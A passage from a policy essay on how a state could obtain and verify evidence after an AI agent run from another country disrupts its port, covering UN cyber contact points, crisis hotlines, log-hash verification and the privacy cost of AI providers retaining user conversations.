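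States also held an exercise in March 2025 in which contacts had to reach each other across time zones. There is no public record of states using the directory to settle a real incident, but there might not be one even if they had, because they are supposed to keep their exchanges confidential.

Governments disagree about the directory's scope. Dominioni reports that some objected to using it for political judgements about other states' conduct, and that proposals to use it for real-time information sharing and settling disputes also raised concerns. States were cautious about giving private companies their own contact points. In the port case, D would therefore find A's diplomat in the directory but not the provider in C.

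These questions have passed to a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the forum's first full session was planned for July 2026, and its specialist groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security advances work, shifts focus to implementation* describes one group on security problems and another on helping states build their capacities. Many members want the forum to keep working by consensus, which would let any state block a decision. The forum could agree on a standard form for questions about an incident, which states have not yet done, but it was not set up to investigate incidents.

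Presidents and generals have their own hotlines. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the link between their nuclear risk centres for cyber incidents too, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. In May 2025 a call between senior Indian and Pakistani officers led to the ceasefire. But the other side can decline a call, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart tried to reach him in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Even if the call were answered, D would receive only assurances and would still want the evidence.

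### When D can't get the records or doesn't believe them

If the importer ran an open-weight model at home, D has to rely on A's government, which it suspects, for the records. A's police might seize the computer and find a complete log, or they might find that she had wiped it. D could not tell in either case whether the search was honest.

D faces a similar problem if the provider is a company in A or in a state that sides with A. Such a company could invent a conversation in which a private citizen asks for an early slot. D's best protection is to compare records held by parties with different interests. The port has the exact time of each cancellation, and the hosting company may have the time of each connection. If the provider's log matches both across several hundred requests, it is less likely to be invented. A match is weaker evidence that the importer's instructions are genuine,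 because a forger could change them without changing the times.

On the first night, A could seize the log and send D only its final hash. D would learn nothing about the contents, but if A released the log a month later, D could check that nobody had altered it in between. This would not rule out a forgery made before A sent the hash, so the sooner A sends it, the stronger the evidence.

A could also let outsiders examine the original machine, as South Korea's defence minister considered doing with the North over the drones. Experts from a state that both sides trust would be more convincing than A's police. They could confirm that the importer asked for an early slot, which would count strongly against a planned attack. But if the log shows that she ordered an attack, they would have to check her phone, her bank account and perhaps the government's files to find out whether anybody had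 put her up to it. A state in a crisis is unlikely to open its files enough to satisfy a rival, so D may have to decide without an answer.

### Other people's conversations

Longer retention would make D's job easier, but it would reduce the privacy of uninvolved people. If Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users each gave it one task a day, a 30-day log would hold 75 million tasks at any time, almost none of which would ever matter to another government. The log would include people's medical appointments, debts and messages to their families.

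Once a company has such records, others can demand them. In 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI told its customers that it normally deletes them within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep them. The court later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with users' identities removed, but a government looking for dissidents would want the identities included.

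Companies are trying different compromises. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved staff read the conversations it keeps under its 30-day rule, normally after an automated system has flagged them, and records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. OpenAI's newer system leaves the content with the customer, which protects privacy better but is little use to D if the customer is the suspect. Mishcon de Reya expects mandatory retention may put off some privacy-conscious users, who could run open-weight models at home instead.

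D needs only one person's conversations, and it usually knows within a day or two which server to ask about. A short retention period would serve D almost as well as keeping everything for years, provided that the victim notices the damage promptly and a preservation request reaches the right company within hours. The port noticed its damage promptly, but the Medicare breach was not noticed in time.
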